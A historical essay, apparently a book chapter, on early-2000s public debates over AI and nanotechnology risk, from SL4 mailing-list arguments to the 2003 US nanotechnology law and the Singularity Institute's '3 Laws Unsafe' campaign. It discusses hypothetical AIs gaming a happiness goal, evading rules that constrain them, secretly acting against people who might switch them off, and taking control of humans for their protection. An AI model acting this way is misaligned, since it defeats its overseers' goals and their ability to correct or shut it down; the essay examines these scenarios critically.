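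Hibbard replied the next morning that only a crude machine would behave like this. An intelligent one, he argued, would build a model of the world that linked happiness with family, food, freedom, friends and useful work, and unhappiness with loneliness and drug addiction. He compared such a machine to a baby who starts by liking warmth and milk and grows up to love its mother. He wrote that the sound of happiness in his wife's voice pleased him most, and that he never thought of replacing her with a doll and a tape recording.

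Yudkowsky had much the better of this exchange. A machine with a good model of the world would predict that drugged people live badly, but the rule gave it the goal of producing signs of happiness, and it would use the same model to find the easiest way to produce them. Hibbard had written four days earlier that "Values and intelligence are independent", so he could not rely on greater intelligence to repair a badly chosen value. The baby in his example grows up to love its mother because human beings have many other drives, while the machine would have only one. The law would also have made things worse by putting the same mistake into every powerful AI in the country.

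Hibbard made the fair reply that the same argument would defeat any definition of values that a machine could observe, and that the institute had avoided the problem only by leaving its own goal undefined. Yudkowsky had already admitted he had no full specification. Neither man had a goal that would have been safe to put into law. But the licences, inspectors and chip controls did not depend on the happiness goal, and a government could have used them to stop anyone from building a powerful AI until somebody had a better goal. Hibbard did not propose this, because he wanted the machines built. The passages Hibbard quoted or saved from Yudkowsky's reply attack the goal and the judgement of Congress, not the controls on computers.

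### Whether to trust the public

Some opponents objected to democracy itself, at least on this subject. On 21 May Samantha Atkins wrote that most Americans believed in demons, could not find Iraq on a map and barely understood simple algebra. "Your faith in them is touching," she told Hibbard, adding that the masses did not deserve it. On 29 May Yudkowsky wrote that there was "no divine right of democracy" and that Congress was dangerous because it could not understand how little it knew. He thought that people backed by the voters' indignation would lack the humility to survive the Singularity.

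Hibbard kept these extracts on his website as evidence of contempt for ordinary people. They reminded him of his arguments with Marxists in the 1960s and 1970s, and he warned that movements that claim to serve humanity but despise actual humans cause misery when they get power. He chose the extracts and left out the surrounding messages, so they show the list at its least generous.

Even if Atkins had her facts right, her complaint was irrelevant, because voters did not need algebra to demand safer cars, and they left the engineering to people who understood it. Yudkowsky's worry about Congress was more serious, because a confident legislature might well have required something like Hibbard's happiness goal. But researchers can overestimate their understanding too. Yudkowsky wanted to rely instead on the few researchers who understood the problem, and he said that even he did not yet understand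 it fully.

Hibbard also made an argument about consent that nobody in these exchanges properly answered. If AI grew quickly but did not immediately overpower governments, a frightened public and defensive governments might start what he called a "national security war over AI". He wrote that people resist changes forced on them, and that anyone who respected humanity enough to want it to survive should also respect it enough to ask for its consent.

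The list's members had organised themselves but were unwilling to make a public demand. The leaders of the Singularity Institute did not expect anybody in power to understand one. Hibbard, SL4's strongest advocate of public action, wanted a movement, but in May 2003 he gave readers no petition to sign and no group to join. He thought the political pressure for regulation would become serious only when machines showed real intelligence, and he was content to wait.

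Hibbard (2006) continued to press the point in *The Singularity Summit and regulation of AI*, complaining that the conference had no speaker in favour of government regulation. He suggested James Hughes, the sociologist who had criticised the Extropians' politics. The same day he sent the organisers *A question for Eliezer Yudkowsky*, asking whether the institute intended to build its AI first and take over the world before governments could react and, if not, how anyone would enforce a friendly design without governments.

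## Nanotechnology risk in newspapers and government, 2002–2004

When Hibbard posted a call for a public movement to SL4 in May 2003, he had no petition for anyone to sign. A small Canadian advocacy group was already asking governments to stop research on molecular manufacturing, the building of products with molecular machines. Its members had learned to campaign in disputes over genetically modified (GM) crops, not on newsgroups. At about the same time, largely because of a novel, newspapers and legislators took up the fear of self-copying machines.

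### *Prey*

Michael Crichton, the author of *Jurassic Park*, published *Prey* in November 2002. In the novel, a company loses control of a swarm of tiny flying machines that copy themselves, evolve and hunt people. In Crichton's description of the premise, a cloud of computers, each smaller than a speck of dust, takes pictures over a country like Iraq until it evolves into "a mechanical plague".

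Crichton borrowed the self-copying machines from Drexler, as Phillips (2003) told British academics in *The 'grey-goo' gang takes on humanity's little helpers*. The machines' evolution is harder to reconcile with what nanotechnologists had proposed, because Foresight's guidelines already recommended encrypting blueprints to prevent it. Crichton's plot needs a company that ignored this advice, which is plausible because the guidelines were voluntary.

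Staff of the House Science Committee wrote in a briefing paper in April 2003 that the thriller *Prey* "brought Bill Joy's concerns to a wider public", but they gave no figures. The concerns also became less precise when they reached that public. Phillips described Joy's essay as a warning about "mutant nanoparticles", although Joy had written about machines that copy themselves. Nanoparticles are very small pieces of material, and companies were already putting them in sunscreen.

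### The ETC Group's two demands

The Action Group on Erosion, Technology and Concentration, or ETC Group, worked from Winnipeg on a small budget. Under an earlier name, it had popularised the word "terminator" for a Monsanto technology that made GM seeds sterile, and the outcry led Monsanto to drop its plans to sell the technology. On 28 January 2003 the group announced *The Big Down*, an 80-page report on nanoparticles, nanobiotechnology, nanofabrication and molecular manufacture.

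Semiconductor Digest (2003) reported that the group wanted a shutdown of all research and development on molecular manufacturing and a moratorium on the commercial production of new nanomaterials. The group also wanted an international forum to evaluate new technologies and a United Nations effort to monitor corporations. Critics tended to combine the first two demands. Representative Nick Smith, for example, complained to the House committee about groups that wanted a moratorium on all nanotechnology research and commercialisation.

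This was a public demand, the fourth stage of mobilisation, which readers of Joy's essay had never reached. The group named the work it wanted stopped. By March its director, Pat Mooney, had taken the case to politicians in Brazil and India, and he was due to address members of the European Parliament in June.

The group was less consistent about grey goo. ETC Group's *Green Goo* (2003) called it a "plausible" outcome of nanotechnology, but Mooney told Phillips that the real threat was "green goo", meaning engineered living material. He argued that yeast and fungi already copy themselves, so nobody has to invent self-replication first. Readers of MetaFilter and Slashdot had made much the same point against Joy in 2000. Vicki Colvin, a chemist at Rice University who studied the effects of nanomaterials, replied that green goo was just as speculative.

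By April 2003, ETC Group had turned to a stronger argument, one that did not depend on assemblers and that regulators could act on immediately. In *Size Matters!* (2003), the group argued that manufacturers were scaling up production of nanoparticles and carbon nanotubes although no government in Europe or North America seemed to have rules to protect workers or consumers from them. Colvin agreed that the group had raised valid concerns about releasing nanomaterials into the environment.

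The online communities mostly reacted to the campaign. *From Nanotechnology's Sidelines, One More Warning* (Feder, 2003) covered the report in the *New York Times* on 3 February, and a subscriber forwarded the story to the Extropians just after midnight. The Taipei Times (2003) reprinted it the next day. The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, where Chris Phoenix was director of research, responded on the website Nanotechnology Now that a global shutdown would drive molecular nanotechnology underground and might create a black market. This is a serious objection to the group's first demand but a weak one to the second, because a pause in selling untested products such as face cream is unlikely to lead to secret weapons research.

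### Prince Charles and the Royal Society

In the spring of 2003 British newspapers reported that Prince Charles was worried about nanotechnology. One ran a headline about a crusade against "grey goo" science, and some reports traced his concern to the novel *Prey*. The science minister, Lord Sainsbury, said the government was determined not to let nanotechnology become another media scare like GM crops. In July 2004 Charles wrote in the *Independent on Sunday* that he had never used the term "grey goo" and did not believe that self-copying robots would devour the planet. He had made a more ordinary plea for caution, which newspapers had linked to Drexler's most alarming scenario.

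The physicist Jones (2011), in *What has nanotechnology taught us about contemporary technoscience?*, credits the prince with starting the British public debate. He writes that the government responded by commissioning a study from the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering. Their working group included senior scientists, social scientists, philosophers and representatives of campaigning organisations.

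In their July 2004 report, the two academies said they had found no evidence in the peer-reviewed literature that self-copying mechanical nanorobots were possible, and no interest among mainstream scientists in developing them. Their findings are good evidence that nobody was close to building one, but weaker evidence that nobody ever could, because scientists seldom publish on machines they have no funding or wish to build.

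The working group concentrated on loose nanoparticles and nanotubes. It recommended that regulators treat them as new substances, that factories and laboratories handle them as if they were hazardous, and that people avoid releasing them into the environment until more was known. It rejected a moratorium and called for public debate about nanotechnologies "at a stage when it can inform key decisions about their development". These recommendations met some of the ETC Group's demands on materials but none of its demands on molecular manufacturing.

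### The House hearing of April 2003

The House Science Committee held its hearing on the societal implications of nanotechnology on 9 April 2003, while it was considering a research bill by its chairman, Sherwood Boehlert, and Mike Honda of California. Boehlert said he did not share the fear of grey goo but worried that the debate about nanotechnology could itself turn into grey goo. Two of the four witnesses, Ray Kurzweil and Foresight's president, Christine Peterson, had long taken part in the arguments about molecular nanotechnology. The others were Colvin and Langdon Winner, a political theorist at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute.

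Kurzweil repeated his argument that defences against computer viruses had worked, and this time he answered the objection that those viruses seldom kill anyone. He said this was why so many people were willing to release them and why defenders did not try harder, and that society would respond far more vigorously to a lethal replicator. Winner objected that computer viruses stay inside computer systems, whereas the products of nanotechnology would enter bodies and the biosphere. Kurzweil is probably right about the effort people would make, but Winner wanted small, contained trials because some effects might be irreversible, leaving no second chance to respond.

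The witnesses also disagreed about whether the machines were possible. Kurzweil overstated the agreement among scientists when he told the committee in his written statement that the consensus accepted "nano-assembly" as feasible. Colvin said that most academic researchers saw substantial problems with self-copying machines, and that she thought many of the proposed ways to build them were untenable. Peterson acknowledged the controversy but said that in more than 20 years she had not found a substantive technical argument against molecular manufacturing.

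Representative David Wu of Oregon asked how a molecular machine could copy itself when nobody had built a full-sized machine that could. Kurzweil pointed to living cells, but when Wu asked whether self-copying molecular machines were close, Kurzweil said they were "a number of generations away".

Peterson asked Congress to settle the question through a review in which supporters and critics would present their technical cases to "a group of unbiased physicists", much like the fact forums Drexler had proposed in 1986. She argued that without such a review, nobody would fund a serious project or properly study its effects, and fear of the distant technology would spread to ordinary nanotechnology.

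Peterson also repeated an argument made after the attacks of 2001, that projects would become smaller and easier to hide the longer people waited. She therefore proposed an open international programme that would run alongside an arms control project and might succeed in 10 to 15 years. She told the committee that draft safety rules were already "on the Web", and Kurzweil called them guidelines that "the industry" had written. The rules came from Foresight, an advocacy organisation, and the industry did not yet exist. Even so, they are a clear case of work from the online nanotechnology community reaching legislators.

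Winner (2003) noted on his blog that he was the only witness to question the basic reasons for spending public money on nanotechnology. He thought researchers had powerful tools and were looking for uses for them, when they should start with what society needed. He warned Congress against passing a "Nanoethicist Full Employment Act", because professional ethicists who work closely with scientists rarely say no to them. Instead he proposed panels of ordinary citizens, chosen much like juries, who would hear experts and write policy advice. Dana Rohrabacher of California objected that the panels would provide a forum for "the very nuts that you are trying to overcome".

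On Foresight's site Nanodot, Bryan Bruns had suggested citizens' juries, but Winner's idea seems to have come from a different source. The editor of NetFuture, an online newsletter for which Winner wrote, credited the Loka Institute with advocating such panels.

Brad Sherman, another Californian, was more interested in AI. He called intelligence "the most explosive thing in the universe" and asked the witnesses how long it would be before nanotechnology produced an intelligence greater than any human's. Kurzweil said 26 years, Colvin 45 and Peterson 25 to 30. Winner hoped it would never happen, and thought the public would be deeply distressed to learn that anyone was working towards a successor to the human species. Peterson was surprised that the question had come up. Sherman cited Kurzweil's published forecasts as its source.

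### What Congress kept and what it dropped

The committee accepted an amendment from Sherman, according to a release carried by SpaceNews, so that research on societal concerns would cover "the possible development of non-human intelligence". In May the House passed the bill by 405 to 19. AIP's *House Passes Nanotechnology Bill* (2003) reported that almost three hours of debate had centred on nanotechnology's possible effects on society. Members cited nuclear power, the pesticide DDT and cloning as technologies with unintended consequences.

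The final law, the U.S. Congress' *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act* (2003), is dated 3 December. It requires the national programme to consider the use of nanotechnology in "developing artificial intelligence which exceeds human capacity". The clause made this a topic for research but placed no limits on anyone. In the same year, Yudkowsky dismissed Congress as unable to understand how little it knew. The law also provides for public discussion through citizens' panels, among other methods. Winner had reported in NetFuture in May that his proposal was making progress, "much to everybody's surprise".

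Peterson did less well. The House version of the bill called for a study of molecular manufacturing, including the main technical barriers and a likely timetable. The committee's April summary of the bill doesn't mention this study, so her request may well have led the House to add it. In the final law, Congress instead ordered a study of whether "molecular self-assembly" was feasible for making materials and devices. Self-assembly needs no machine to position the molecules, and chemists had been using it for years. Jones mentions that manufacturers used self-assembling polymers to make stain-resistant trousers.

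The NanoBusiness Alliance, a trade association, had lobbied for the change. Its executive vice president, Nathan Tinker, told a journalist that the alliance had complained to Senator John McCain's staff about the House's "troublesome" section. It wanted the government to focus on technologies that might reach the market within about 15 years. Mark Modzelewski, the alliance's head, still mocked "bloggers, Drexlerians, pseudo-pundits, panderers" for believing that a cabal had removed the study. Adam Keiper noted in The New Atlantis that Modzelewski's colleague had already admitted the lobbying. In the Foresight Institute's *NanoBusiness Alliance spokesman attacks MNT*, Modzelewski instead says the change was made because "the legitimate scientific community" had no interest in Drexler's "futuristic sci-fi notions".

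Bloggers and nanotechnology sites were furious. An industry newsletter excerpted in Foresight Institute's *TNT Weekly deletion of MNT study from nano bill is a farce* (2003) mocked the new study. Rawstern (2003), in *Molecular Nanotechnology*, collected the complaints and urged readers to ask their representatives for the original study, but did so on 9 December, six days after the bill became law. Tinker's association had spoken to the right Senate office that autumn, while the wording could still change.

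Some of the critics also overstated their loss. Phoenix's centre wrote that the Act "deliberately excludes study of molecular nanotechnology". But Congress also ordered a study of whether responsible development needed standards or guidelines, on topics including self-replicating nanoscale machines, their release in natural environments, encryption and defensive technologies. All of these appear in Foresight's guidelines or in the older debates about shields, although "encryption" may just mean the protection of data. Congress had still dropped the study that might have shown whether anyone could build self-replicating machines.

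### Drexler and Smalley

The best-known scientific opponent of molecular manufacturing was Richard Smalley, a Nobel prize-winning chemist who had come to nanotechnology through Drexler's first book. In *Scientific American* in September 2001, he calculated that even at a billion bonds a second, one assembler would need about 19 million years to make 30 grams of a typical material, which takes at least 6 × 10²³ bonds. He concluded, as others had, that assemblers would have to copy themselves, then gave two reasons why nobody could build even the first one.

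Smalley wrote that putting every atom where it belonged "would require magic fingers", and he described two problems. He called the first "fat fingers". How an atom bonds depends on the atoms around it, so he argued that a machine would have to control all of them and not only the one it was placing. That would take many fingers, which are also made of atoms and would not all fit into a space about a nanometre across. He called the second problem "sticky fingers", because the atom would bond to the finger that carried it and the machine often could not release it in the right place.

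Drexler answered in an open letter in April 2003. According to the Foresight Institute's *Is the Revolution Real?*, he wrote that neither Feynman nor any later technical proposal had involved such fingers. An assembler would bring reactive molecules together in the right position and let ordinary chemistry form the bonds, as enzymes and ribosomes do in living cells. His allies had also calculated how a tool might release an atom. In a reaction that Ralph Merkle studied with a colleague, the tool presses a reactive carbon atom onto a diamond surface, twists by 90 degrees to break one of the two bonds holding the atom to the tool, and pulls away to break the other, leaving the atom on the surface.

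*Chemical & Engineering News*, the magazine of the American Chemical Society, printed the exchange on 1 December 2003. According to Foresight, Smalley now accepted that something like an enzyme could do precise chemistry. But he argued that enzymes need water and can make little beyond the "meat and bone of biology" in it, so a machine that worked this way could not make diamond gears. Foresight replied that chemists had known since 1984 that many enzymes also work in organic solvents, and that a few work on vapours without any liquid.

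Foresight was not a neutral judge, but Drexler had the stronger argument about fingers and water. Smalley attacked a design his opponents had not proposed, then relied on an overly broad claim about enzymes. This does not show that molecular manufacturing would work. Merkle had calculated only one step of a process that would need enormous numbers of steps with very few errors, and nobody had built a machine to carry them out. Foresight went too far when it called the idea of scientific evidence against the technology "a chemists' urban legend".

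Smalley ended by accusing Drexler and the people around him of having "scared our children". He had read 30 essays by schoolchildren near Houston and found that nearly half assumed self-copying nanobots were possible, and that most were deeply worried about them. The essays were the best entries in a competition for young enthusiasts, so they are poor evidence of what most children thought, but they do suggest that the scenario had spread well beyond sci.nanotech. Rudy Baum, an editor at the magazine, observed that Smalley also believed talk of danger threatened public support for nanotechnology. That would explain why he argued so fiercely, but it doesn't affect whether assemblers can work.

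### Who could speak for nanotechnology

In *Bounding an emerging technology*, Kaplan and Radin (2011) wanted to explain why people saw a debate between Drexler and Smalley at all, more than who won it. Their main case was *Chemical & Engineering News*, an example of what they call "para-scientific media", publications with close ties to formal scientific journals that also try to reach people outside the specialism. In their account, Drexler and Smalley each used the magazine to draw the boundary of legitimate nanotechnology where it suited them. They also say the magazine's staff used the two men to turn complicated uncertainties into two opposed views, which attracted readers and influenced policy and research.

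Drexler's side valued the recognition. Foresight had published freely on its own website for years, but it treated a printed cover story as a sign of wider acceptance. Peterson said that the story showed molecular manufacturing "is going mainstream". A magazine for chemists could give Drexler standing that no mailing list could, even though it also printed a Nobel laureate's dismissal of his work.

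The two-sided argument about whether assemblers were possible also left out the position of Colvin, who was sceptical about replicators but worried about nanoparticles. Schummer and Baird (2004), in *Nanotech Challenges, Part I*, describe a debate with many more participants, including science fiction authors, business leaders and transhumanists, who all had their own views of the risks.

The printed exchange could not have influenced Congress's change to the study, however, because it appeared only two days before the bill became law, when the wording was already final. Smalley's earlier attacks may have made Drexler's ideas easier to dismiss, but lobbyists had asked for the change.

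### A factory with rubber feet

In 2004 Phoenix and Drexler published "Safe Exponential Manufacturing" in the journal *Nanotechnology*. They argued that molecular manufacturing does not need free-living replicators, because machines that cannot copy themselves would be simpler and more efficient. Phoenix had described the alternative, a desktop factory full of molecular tools, to Slashdot readers in 2001. A factory could make the parts for a second factory, and the two could make parts for two more, so production could still grow exponentially without free-living machines. This also addresses Smalley's objection about the 19 million years, because many tools would work at once.

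Drexler (2004), in *You have been 'grey gooed'*, compared such a factory to a desktop printer, a bulky machine with a fan and small rubber feet. He concluded that nobody would have an incentive to do the difficult engineering that a runaway replicator requires. This is a good answer to the fear of an accident, because a manufacturer would gain nothing by giving the machine the ability to forage, but it is weaker against the fear of an attack, because people write computer viruses without any commercial reason to. Drexler also accepted that no physical law forbids runaway replication. He thought the chief danger was what people would deliberately do with the technology, including building powerful weapons that do not copy themselves.

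Drexler complained that the grey goo story had made this harder to discuss. He had described the worst case in 1986 because he feared that people would be too dazzled by the benefits to think about the risks. Instead, swarms of "nanobugs" had come to dominate the popular picture of nanotechnology, and scientists who wanted to protect their research had responded by denying that his original ideas could work. Jones, no follower of Drexler, agrees that the extreme fears gave mainstream scientists a strong reason to call Drexler's vision impossible. The new paper did not help much. The *Sydney Morning Herald* reported Drexler as saying there was "nothing to fear from nanotechnology", then reported his warning about weapons two sentences later.

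Drexler wrote that if he could start again, he would describe desktop factories sooner and avoid a name as catchy as "grey goo". He said that researchers had begun to discard the idea of small self-copying machines more than a decade earlier. Journalists and novelists had kept the idea alive, but so had Foresight, the institute Drexler had co-founded. In 2000 Foresight made such machines the subject of its strictest safety rule, and in April 2003 Peterson, speaking for the institute, still told Congress that molecular machines might make too many copies of themselves, "as bacteria do".

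## Two online campaigns of 2004

Supporters of molecular manufacturing complained about the American nanotechnology law only after it had passed. The next year, two organisations from the same online circles planned campaigns in advance. In February 2004 the Extropy Institute held an online conference to answer a report by President George W. Bush's advisers, and in July the Singularity Institute launched a website to coincide with a Hollywood film about robots. According to the Extropy Institute's *Conferences & Summits*, the Singularity Institute had already helped to sponsor the Extropians' 2001 conference, where Yudkowsky spoke on a panel about friendly superintelligence.

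### The Vital Progress Summit

In October 2003 the President's Council on Bioethics released *Beyond Therapy*, a sceptical report on using biotechnology to make healthy people stronger, happier or longer-lived. Extropians had wanted to use technology in these ways since 1988. In response, Natasha Vita-More, by then president of the Extropy Institute, chaired a Vital Progress Summit on the institute's website from 15 to 29 February 2004. Extropy Institute (2004) advertised the summit as a discussion and debate, but announced in the same press release that the keynote speakers would counter the report.

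The institute named 13 speakers. Several had already taken part in the arguments over nanotechnology and AI, including Kurzweil, Minsky, Freitas, Peterson and More. Others studied ageing, such as Aubrey de Grey of Cambridge and Roy Walford of UCLA. Later, More listed only ten of the 13 as keynote participants and wrote that the other three had "supported" the summit. Those three were Minsky, the Princeton molecular biologist Lee Silver and Michael West, who ran the biotechnology company Advanced Cell Technology. They may have contributed little beyond the useful publicity their names brought.

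The publicity mostly reached people who were likely to agree. A first press release, Extropy Institute's *Artists for Smart Biotechnology! Press Release* (2004), appeared on the digital art site Rhizome the day before the summit opened. Fight Aging!, a website that campaigned for longer lives, used *Vital Progress Summit Gearing Up For The 15th* to urge everyone who wanted to live longer to sign up. No count of sign-ups seems to survive. Kurzweil (2004) did acknowledge danger in *Statement for Extropy Institute Vital Progress Summit*, where he called technology a double-edged sword that serves people's destructive natures as well as their creative ones.

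As the summit was ending, the administration removed two supporters of stem cell and cloning research from the council and replaced them with people closer to its chairman, Leon Kass. Fight Aging!'s *Longevity Meme Newsletter, March 08 2004* reported that certain weblogs and columnists had discussed little but bioethics for ten days, although the mainstream press had not yet picked up the story. This could have been the kind of spark that Gurak and Logie describe, because opponents had a specific decision to protest against and a single government that could reverse it. The Extropians were already organised and had a public forum open that week, but the summit's main product did not mention the council's members.

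That product was a general rule for making decisions about new technologies. Vita-More had promised a response to the precautionary principle, a policy statement to counter the council's report *Beyond Therapy*, and resources for internet users. The rule responded to the precautionary principle but did not discuss the report.

### The Proactionary Principle

Governments and environmental groups use several versions of the precautionary principle. The version in the Rio Declaration of 1992 applies to threats of serious or irreversible damage, and rejects scientific uncertainty as a reason for postponing "cost-effective measures". The stricter version in the Wingspread Declaration of 1998 covers any threat of harm to health or the environment, and puts the burden of proof on those who propose an activity. More wrote *The Proactionary Principle* as a replacement, drawing on the summit's discussions,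 and published it as a draft for public comment.

| | Precautionary principle (Wingspread) | Proactionary Principle |
|---|---|---|
| Who has to prove their case | People who propose the activity | People who propose to restrict it |
| When to restrict an activity | It threatens harm, even if nobody has fully established cause and effect | The possible harm is both severe and reasonably likely |
| What to weigh | Possible harm from the activity | Harm, lost benefits, natural dangers and the costs of the restriction itself |
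| Uncertain dangers | A reason to act early | A lower priority than known dangers |

More's best argument was that restrictions can also kill people. If a regulator bans a pesticide because traces of it might cause cancer, food may cost more and people may eat worse. If it delays a medicine, patients may die who would have lived. A regulator that considers only the dangers of a new technology will miss these losses. More also thought people feared synthetic chemicals too much and natural ones too little.

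More was less fair to the precautionary principle, which he wanted to replace. He described the differences between its versions carefully, then declared them all inadequate, using some objections that apply only to the strictest. The Rio wording, for example, does not shift the burden of proof to the innovator. More also quoted, without naming a source, a version that would permit no new technology until somebody had proved it harmless. Nobody could meet that standard, so it is easy to argue that it would have prevented electricity and clean water. His list also included X-rays, a mixed example, because many of the first people to work with them suffered burns and cancers that a little precaution would have prevented.

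The Principle has a larger problem with catastrophes. Max More wanted people to learn "by acting" and repair the damage afterwards, an approach Bostrom had already ruled out for existential risks. He also preferred the common law, under which people pay for the injuries they cause. But David Forrest had pointed out, in the paper that Joy cited, that no company could pay for destroying the biosphere.

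More did tell decision makers to give irreversible harms priority over temporary ones, which would favour action on extinction. But in the same clause he told them to prefer the measure with the highest expected value "by giving priority to more certain over less certain threats". Expected value and certainty can lead to different priorities. Suppose that one danger is certain to kill a million people and another has a 1% chance of killing everyone. With the 6.4 billion people alive in 2004, the second danger has an expected toll of 64 million, so it would come first under expected value but second under certainty. Grey goo and superhuman AI were both uncertain and distant, and the Principle ranks them low on both counts. Freitas, one of the keynote speakers, had proposed a moratorium on foraging, self-copying machines in 2000. Under the Principle, he would have had to show that such a machine,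 which nobody had built, was reasonably likely to cause a disaster.

Holbrook and Briggle (2013), comparing the two principles in *Knowing and acting*, point out that how much people want to know before acting depends on who will gain and who will be harmed, a question that More's factors leave out. A company that profits from an activity may be happy to fix problems as they appear, while its neighbours would rather wait until they know their water is safe.

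The Extropians organised the summit well, with a chair, speakers, a timetable and an agreed opponent, and they produced a text within months. They came close to making a public demand but did not make one. Vita-More declared that nobody had the right to make her grow old "crippled or senile", but this was not a request that an official could grant. More asked readers to send comments on the draft to his own institute's board. He also wanted decision makers to rely on science, "not popular perception", even though he was seeking the public's support.

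In November 2005 More was still revising the text. In *The Proactionary Principle*, a message to the institute's mailing list extropy-chat, More (2005) asked for comments on an "almost-final version" and mentioned that he was halfway through a book about the principle. A later version added a requirement that decision makers set a date for reviewing each decision. More clearly said who should adopt the principle only after that, in a 2006 journal article, where he wrote that regulatory agencies, if they had to be involved, should use it instead of the precautionary principle. The institute had planned a second summit for the winter of 2005.

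### Why the Three Laws would not work

The Singularity Institute chose a subject that far more people had heard of. Isaac Asimov first set out his Three Laws of Robotics in the short story "Runaround" in 1942, according to Wikipedia's *Three Laws of Robotics* (2007). In order of priority, they are:

1. A robot must not injure a human being, or let one come to harm by failing to act.
2. A robot must obey human orders, unless an order conflicts with the First Law.
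3. A robot must protect itself, unless doing so conflicts with the first two laws.

The institute argued that Asimov's laws were too simple, open to different interpretations, centred on human ways of thinking, and "adversarial". Its argument was copied to a blog that May as *Asimov Laws* (2004). Michael Ames gave the clearest example in a piece for the campaign's website. He took the second half of the First Law literally and concluded that robots would turn humanity into "a clutch of coddled infants". A robot that must prevent all harm would have to stop people from driving, smoking or using a circular saw. It would ignore orders to go away, because the First Law takes priority over obedience. The robot would not be malfunctioning or hostile, and a more capable robot would protect everyone more thoroughly. Yudkowsky had raised the same kind of objection in his 1998 dispute with Bostrom.

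On Slashdot, mark-t gave the best defence of the Laws. He argued that locking people up for their own safety is a serious harm, so a sensible robot would weigh the loss of freedom against the danger and usually leave them alone. This answers the example but gives up most of what makes the Laws attractive. The robot has to decide how much freedom is worth, how likely each danger is, and how to balance one person's interests against another's. Its safety depends on those judgements, and the First Law does not specify how its designers can get them right.

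The charge that the Laws were adversarial meant that they treated the machine as something that might want to act differently and that its makers had to hold back. Subscribers to the Extropians list had argued about this in November 1999, in a thread preserved in Finlayson (1999), *Re: Asimov Laws*. Ross Finlayson thought the Laws well founded and saw no reason not to build them into machines. Dan Fabulich replied with Yudkowsky's argument that a law is never a single line of code, because the designers also need code to stop the AI from changing the law, and more code to protect that code. A machine cleverer than its designers would need to find only one gap. The institute's work on Friendly AI therefore aimed for a machine that would not look for gaps.

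It did not yet know how to build one. Tyler Emerson, its new executive director, admitted in May that "a great deal of work remains to be done" on the theory. The campaign could show that a popular answer was wrong but could not yet offer a finished alternative.

### Planning "3 Laws Unsafe"

Emerson took up his post in March 2004, and in April the institute made Michael Anissimov, who had been a volunteer for two years, its advocacy director. By 10 May a call for help was circulating, and a blogger reposted it under the title *3 Laws Unsafe* (2004). The institute planned to launch a website when *I, Robot* was released on 16 July. It invited people to join a volunteers' mailing list and use an internal wiki.

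In *The SIAI Voice*, the institute's first bulletin, Emerson (2004) asked for designers to build the site as a blog, writers to supply articles, and promoters to get it ranked high in searches for words connected with the film. The last request shows that he understood well how a small group could benefit from a film studio's advertising. Volunteers met in an online chat room every Sunday at 7 p.m. Eastern time for "planning and action". Emerson thanked nine of them, including Ames, by name for their work in March and April.

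The institute had very little money. The one-time gifts listed for March and April total $8,600, of which one person gave $7,000. Five others had promised a total of $280 a month. Emerson also announced that major donors would match other people's gifts up to $10,000, and one donor had pledged the first $2,000. The money was for a "subsistence salary" for Yudkowsky. The bulletin includes no separate budget for the campaign, which seems to have run mostly on unpaid work.

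On the day the call for help was circulating, Mike Lorrey argued on extropy-chat that the words in Asimov's Laws would not keep their meaning, and that an AI might decide it had become a god and was no longer a robot. Tymes (2004), in *"3 Laws Unsafe" by the Singularity Institute*, answered that designers could avoid this by writing "this unit" instead of "a robot". He agreed that the Laws were unsafe, but remarked that many of Asimov's stories were about how they went wrong. In one, an expensive robot with an unusually strong Third Law and a weak Second Law got stuck in a loop after receiving an order that would have destroyed it. In others, robots put humanity's good above that of individuals and secretly acted against people who might switch them off.

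Tymes had found the campaign's main weakness, that Asimov's readers already knew its message. The institute partly accepted this, saying it wanted to continue "the Asimov tradition of deconstructing the 3 Laws". It was aiming at people who knew the Laws but had not read the stories. Such people certainly existed, and Finlayson may have been one, but the institute offered no evidence that the Laws were "often taken seriously", as it claimed.

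### From SL4 to Slashdot

On 15 July Emerson (2004) sent the announcement *Singularity Institute Announces "3 Laws Unsafe" Campaign* to SL4 and extropy-chat at the same time. Emerson promised articles, weekly polls, a blog, a free newsletter and a reading list. In the announcement, Anissimov said that Kurzweil and Joy had begun to inform the public about AI but that "much more awareness is now needed".

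Contributors to the site included Anders Sandberg and the novelist Greg Bear, who had both spoken at the Extropians' 2001 conference. *Tuulimyllyt päreiksi* (2004), a Finnish blog post, quoted both. Sandberg warned against trusting a rule because it is simple, and Bear asked whether the Ten Commandments were only a longer version of the Three Laws. The site also had a flyer that the institute asked people to print and hand out at cinemas.

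The news spread quickly, mainly because Emerson posted it to several sites himself. He submitted *Singularity Institute on "3 Laws* to Foresight's Nanodot, where no comments survive. On 16 July the popular weblog Boing Boing ran a short notice in Emerson's own words, and Slashdot used almost the same text. In 1990, by contrast, thousands of strangers had forwarded Larry Seiler's warning about Lotus because it affected them personally. A few people passed on the new campaign without being asked, including Ontoplankton, who told members of Physics Forums that AI safety would need less simplistic methods as the technology progressed.

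No figures seem to survive for visitors to the site, newsletter subscribers or flyers handed out. The donations in the bulletin all came before the launch, so they don't show whether the campaign raised money. The only measure of the campaign's reach is the number of comments on Slashdot, which is misleading. There were 639, compared with 408 on Joy's essay in 2000.

### What Slashdot's readers discussed

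The Slashdot story, Emerson and Rob Carr's *I, Robot Hits the Theaters*, combined Emerson's notice with Carr's much longer review of the film. About 100 comments survive in a copy that keeps only those scored 3 or more. Roughly 30 are about the film, including its script, music and product names, and another 20 or so are about Asimov's fiction. About 20 discuss whether Asimov's laws of robotics, or any others, could make a real machine safe. The rest are jokes, asides or titles whose text is lost. Only about six of the surviving comments mention the campaign or its website. The boundaries between these categories are a matter of judgement, and the surviving comments may be more serious than the 500 or so that are missing, since readers may have given serious comments higher scores.

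The 20 or so comments on safety were often good. Pavon thought the Laws were impossible to implement because even humans cannot reliably predict whether an action will hurt someone. Pavon also expected useful robots to arrive long before robots that could follow the Laws. Cavio pointed out that programmers could not yet prevent simple memory errors, let alone write three abstract rules without a mistake. Spitzak imagined a bug that multiplied the rule against harming people by a negative number, making the robot try to kill as many people as possible. He was joking, but a machine that pursues a numerical goal could fail this way.

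One commenter, who had worked for a company that made industrial robots, wrote that people so often give robots self-destructive orders that, in practice, protecting the machine comes before obeying. His company also preferred a robot that froze to one that moved unexpectedly, because a frozen robot is less likely to hurt anyone. His account was better evidence about safe design than Asimov's stories. It suggests freezing as a fallback, which Asimov's First Law would forbid because a robot that stops may let someone come to harm.

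CommieLib argued that cleverer robots would be safer because they could foresee more dangers. Someone replied that in Asimov's books the cleverest robots were the most likely to put humanity's interests above those of individual people. The reply also applies to the film, in which a central computer decides to take control of people for their own protection. Everyone who watched the film therefore saw a version of the campaign's argument.

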